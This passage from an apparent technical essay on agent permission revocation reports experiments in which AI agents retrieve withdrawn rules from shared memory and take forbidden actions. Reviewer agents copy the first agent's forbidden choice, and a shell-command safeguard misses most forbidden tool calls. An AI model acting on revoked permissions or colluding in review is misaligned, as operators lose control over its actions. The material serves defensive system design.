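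One of the two set-ups was a system called mem0 with its normal filter switched off, so the 43.1% overstates the risk for people who use its default settings. But that filter also depends on a mark. When Shen and colleagues gave the systems plain text stating that a rule had changed, mem0 and two others did not record the withdrawal in any of the nine scenarios. Another system, Zep, recorded it in six but didn't show the mark to the application, so the application couldn't filter by it.

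### How a withdrawn rule spreads

Filtering fails once an agent has saved a conclusion based on the old rule. Suppose an agent approves a release with one reviewer and then notes in its memory that it did so. The note is new and unmarked, so the filter lets it through to the next agent.

Shen and colleagues followed cases in which the first agent had already chosen the forbidden act. When software saved that decision directly, the next agent made the same kind of choice in 71.6% of runs despite the filter, and the rate rose to 83.1% two steps later. When the decision went through the memory system's normal processing, which discarded most of the notes, the rates were 7.5% and 12.8%.

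A second agent doesn't provide an independent check if it reads the same memory. In another test, one agent acted, a second reviewed what policy required, and a third planned the next task. When the first chose the forbidden act, the reviewer also chose it 96.3% of the time. Without a saved note from the first agent, the figure was still 81.7%, because the reviewer's own question retrieved the old rule. Filtering what every agent read reduced the rate to zero, but filtering only what the first agent read would leave the reviewer exposed to the old rule.

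Shen and colleagues also built a guard that looks for contradictory facts and withholds the older one, even if neither is marked. With mem0 and unmarked rules, it prevented every forbidden act. But in one configuration it also withheld 6 of 24 current facts, and it caught only 4 of 14 withdrawn facts in Zep. It might be more reliable to record which rule each saved decision relied on, so that withdrawing the rule also flags the decision. Shajari's dependency map does something similar for permissions.

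These results concern what agents choose to do. A decision point outside the model can still refuse a bad request, but only if it checks for the right thing. In a test with decoy tools, the rate at which agents used a forbidden tool was 17.2% with or without a safeguard that blocked dangerous shell commands, because most of their calls didn't look dangerous. The rate was 2.2% when the filter removed the old rule first.

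Parakhin notes that revoking a token doesn't erase what the model has already read. A company may therefore also have to end the agent's session and clear its saved notes.

### When the revocation service cannot be reached

An enforcement point will eventually be unable to check whether a permission still holds. It can fail closed and refuse the action, which stops legitimate work during an outage. Or it can rely on the last status it received, which lets agents act after their permission has been revoked. Liu and colleagues tested the states that a system can be in but didn't recommend one policy for all of them, since the right choice depends on the application.

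When a lookup fails, the enforcement point can at least detect that something is wrong. With notices, the absence of a message could mean either that nobody has revoked anything or that the connection has failed. No protocol can deliver a notice to an unreachable gateway, but the issuer can send a short message every few seconds, even when nothing has changed, so that the gateway can detect a failure when the messages stop.

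Long-lived tokens make the second choice easier. Microsoft's *Resilience with continuous access evaluation* presents longer lifetimes combined with early revocation as a way to make applications more resilient. An application with a 28-hour token can keep working if Entra ID is unavailable for an afternoon. However, an attacker who can block the revocation notices can also keep using a token for up to 28 hours.

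An operation limit helps here because it works without a connection. As Parakhin points out, an agent that is cut off from the issuer can use up its remaining operations but can't get more. A company could set a time limit too. With a grace period g, an agent that loses contact can carry out at most:

min(remaining operations, v × g)

An agent that makes two calls a second can make at most 60 calls in a 30-second grace period, or 20 if its credential has only 20 calls left.

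Like the maximum age of a fact, the grace period should depend on the act. It could perhaps be an hour for reading public documentation, but there should be none for a payment or a deletion. Refusing can also do harm, for example when an agent needs to restart failed servers during the same network fault that cut off the revocation service. For such cases, the company could approve a short list of recovery actions in advance and block everything else, or have an engineer with separate emergency access do the work.
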